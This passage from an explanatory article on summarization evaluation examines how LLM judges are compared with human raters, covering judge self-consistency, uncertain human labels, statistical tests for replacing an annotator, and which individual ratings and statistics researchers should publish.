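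These ratings concern relevance, but a study of faithfulness with 16 systems would face the same problem unless the correlation was very high. Better labels can help somewhat. In Krishna and colleagues' study, for example, clause-by-clause judgments narrowed the intervals. Deutsch and colleagues' method doesn't resample raters, so it doesn't show how much the correlation would change with different raters.

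Overlapping intervals don't prove that two metrics are equally good, because both metrics scored the same summaries. Deutsch and colleagues recommend comparing them with a permutation test. The test puts the two metrics' scores on the same scale, then repeatedly swaps them on a random half or so of the summaries and recalculates the difference between the two correlations with the human scores. If the real difference is larger than almost all the differences after swapping, chance is unlikely to explain it. Most of the metrics Deutsch and colleagues tested did not consistently improve on ROUGE.

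### Judges that disagree with themselves

An LLM judge's inconsistency lowers its correlation with people too, because the attenuation formula includes the judge's reliability as well as the human raters'. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three language models three times each, with identical prompts and settings, on SummaC, a benchmark that pools six datasets of summaries labeled consistent or inconsistent with their sources. The table gives alpha between each model's runs and the model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two labels. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

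| Judge | Alpha between runs | One run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

With a reliability of 0.33, Llama's labels from one run could correlate at most about 0.57 with perfect human labels. Voting over three runs raised every model's accuracy by one to three points.

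Turning off random sampling makes the model give the same answer every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts performance, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run, which is within the normal variation between runs. The clearer drawback is losing the gain from voting. Llama without sampling would have an alpha of 1 with itself and still be right only 58.4% of the time, so a judge's perfect agreement with itself is not evidence that its labels are correct.

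These models are no longer the best available, and Qwen3 was more consistent and more accurate than the older Llama 3.1. But anyone who uses a newer judge can easily repeat the check.

### When human labels are uncertain

Papers often justify using an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how uncertain human labels can make a judge appear to agree this well.

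Suppose two people give yes/no labels and agree on only 40% of the items. A judge that tosses a coin will agree with each of them on about 50% of the items, so it appears to outperform the humans. When the two people disagree about an item, any third yes/no label must match one of them.

The effect also appears in real data. MNLI is a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Elangovan and colleagues labeled about 10,000 of its sentence pairs with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, sampling 20 labels per pair and taking the most common one.

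| Items | Share | Alpha among people | Alpha between the model's and people's majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At most three agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model seems to match people overall, but it gave a different answer on 11% of the items where people were unanimous. Those errors matter most in practice, and the overall figure doesn't show them.

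Neither comparison is quite fair, however. The alpha among people describes single raters, but the model's alpha compares two majority labels, which contain less noise. If alpha is treated as a reliability, one person's labels should correlate at about √(0.70 × 0.92), or 0.80, with the combined result of five other people. On that rough estimate, the model's 0.72 falls short of a human rater. On the unanimous items, the comparison is biased against the model, because the human alpha is 1.00 only by selection and a sixth person would not agree with every label. The best comparison would be to hold back one human rater and score both that person and the model against the remaining raters.

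### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Several statistical tests try to compare automatic judges fairly with human raters. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one human rater at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated alpha. The model passed if alpha stayed equivalent, within a margin based on how much alpha differed between two groups of people.

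| Task | People | With the model | With random labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating films | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Judging whether political statements are true | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The model passed for films (p = 0.004) but failed for political statements (p = 0.155), even though alpha hardly changed in either. For the political statements, replacing a person with random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, far less than the margin. The random labels also failed, but they came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than the model did. The test can't separate a good judge from a useless one under these conditions, because one rater in a group of 43 takes part in fewer than 5% of the pairs that alpha compares, and these raters barely agreed in the first place.

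*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the fairer design of holding back one rater. For each item, the test checks whether the model or the held-back rater is closer to the remaining raters, and counts a tie for both. This is repeated for every rater. The model passes if it does well enough, by a significance test, against at least half of them. Because a model is cheaper than expert raters, the test allows its share of wins and ties to be up to 20 percentage points lower than the expert's.

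Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. On SummEval, whose raters were experts, none passed without examples in the prompt. When the four qualities were tested separately, most models passed as replacements for an expert on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency, which is SummEval's term for faithfulness.

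On SummEval, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12) but the highest average share of wins and ties (0.62), while GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) and a share of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. If experts give most summaries a 5, a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 will often match them even if it can't tell good summaries from bad ones. Two models did pass the test once the prompt included four rated examples. Calderon and colleagues credit the examples with bringing the models' use of the scale closer to the experts', but this can happen without the models finding more errors.

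Both tests need the same people to rate every item, which is uncommon in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and at least three human labels for each, replaces one of the labels with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, a model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by at most 10%. Among 18 models on 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each model.

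Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha among people is at least 0.2. Some arithmetic supports this limit by showing that a bad judge passes more easily when raters agree less. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs of raters include the one whose labels are replaced, so random labels cut alpha to about a third of its value. If alpha starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.10, which is below the 0.23 that the margin allows, so the random labels fail. If it starts at 0.10, it falls to 0.03, which is above the 0.01 that the margin allows, so they pass. Random labels start to pass when alpha among people is below about 0.13.

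### Matching the majority is not being right

All three tests measure how closely a judge agrees with the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their own test always gives the raters' majority label, or their mean on a numerical scale. This judge is therefore wrong about any sentence that the majority labels wrongly.

The earlier example shows how misleading this can be. Its 100 sentences contain five obvious errors and ten hard ones that each rater misses 70% of the time. The table compares three judges with the majority label of three raters and with the true labels.

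| Judge | Matches the majority | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Finds only the obvious errors | 97.8% | 90% |
| One more human rater | 96.1% | 93% |
| Finds every error | 92.2% | 100% |

Scoring judges by agreement with the majority reverses their order. The judge that finds none of the hard errors matches the majority more often than a human rater does, and a paper could report this as better than human performance. The judge that finds every error scores lowest because it contradicts the majority on about eight sentences where the majority is wrong.

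A lenient scoring rule hides more errors. Ke and colleagues' benchmark counts a model's label as correct if at least two of the five human labels match it. In the two-label task on medical privacy, the human raters split 3–2 on about 20% of the items, so either label counted as correct on those items, and random guessing would score about 60% on the whole task.

The cases in which a judge contradicts the majority are therefore the most informative. Someone should check a random sample of them against the source, without knowing which label came from the judge, and also check a sample of the cases in which both agree. If the judge is right in most of the disagreements, its imperfect agreement with the majority counts in its favor. Labels that combine several methods of finding errors, like those in *STORYSUMM*, are also a better standard than one panel's vote.

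### What to publish

Readers can check for most of these problems only if researchers publish the individual ratings. Each row of the data file should contain the item, its source document, the system that wrote it, the rating and a code for the rater. Codes such as R1 and R2 protect raters' privacy while letting others measure leniency, fit a mixed-effects model or discover that one person supplied most of the low scores. Individual ratings can't be recovered from averages. Narayanan notes that one public version of SummEval contains a single averaged score for each summary, so its raters can't be analyzed.

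Researchers should also describe who rated what. In Steen and Markert's survey of 95 human evaluations of summarization systems from 2017 to 2019, only 26 fully described how raters were assigned to summaries, and only six of the 49 crowdsourced studies did. For 58 of the 95, readers couldn't find out how many people took part.

The paper itself needs a few figures: alpha with its distance function and a confidence interval, the reliability of whatever average or vote the study uses, and the distribution of scores. For an LLM judge, it also needs the model version, the prompt and the scores from each run. An invented example fits in a short paragraph:

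Twenty raters each scored 30 summaries, 15 from each system, on a scale of 1 to 5. Every summary received three ratings. Interval alpha was 0.30 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.38, from resampling articles), and the mean of three ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.56. Of all ratings, 68% were 5, 20% were 4 and 12% were lower.

A perfect judge's expected correlation with the published averages is therefore about 0.75, though the uncertainty in alpha means this ceiling could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.80. If raters share errors, even a perfect judge could fall below that range. The comparison also depends heavily on the 12% of ratings below 4, so it would help to check in the data file whether the summaries that received them were rated low by more than one person.
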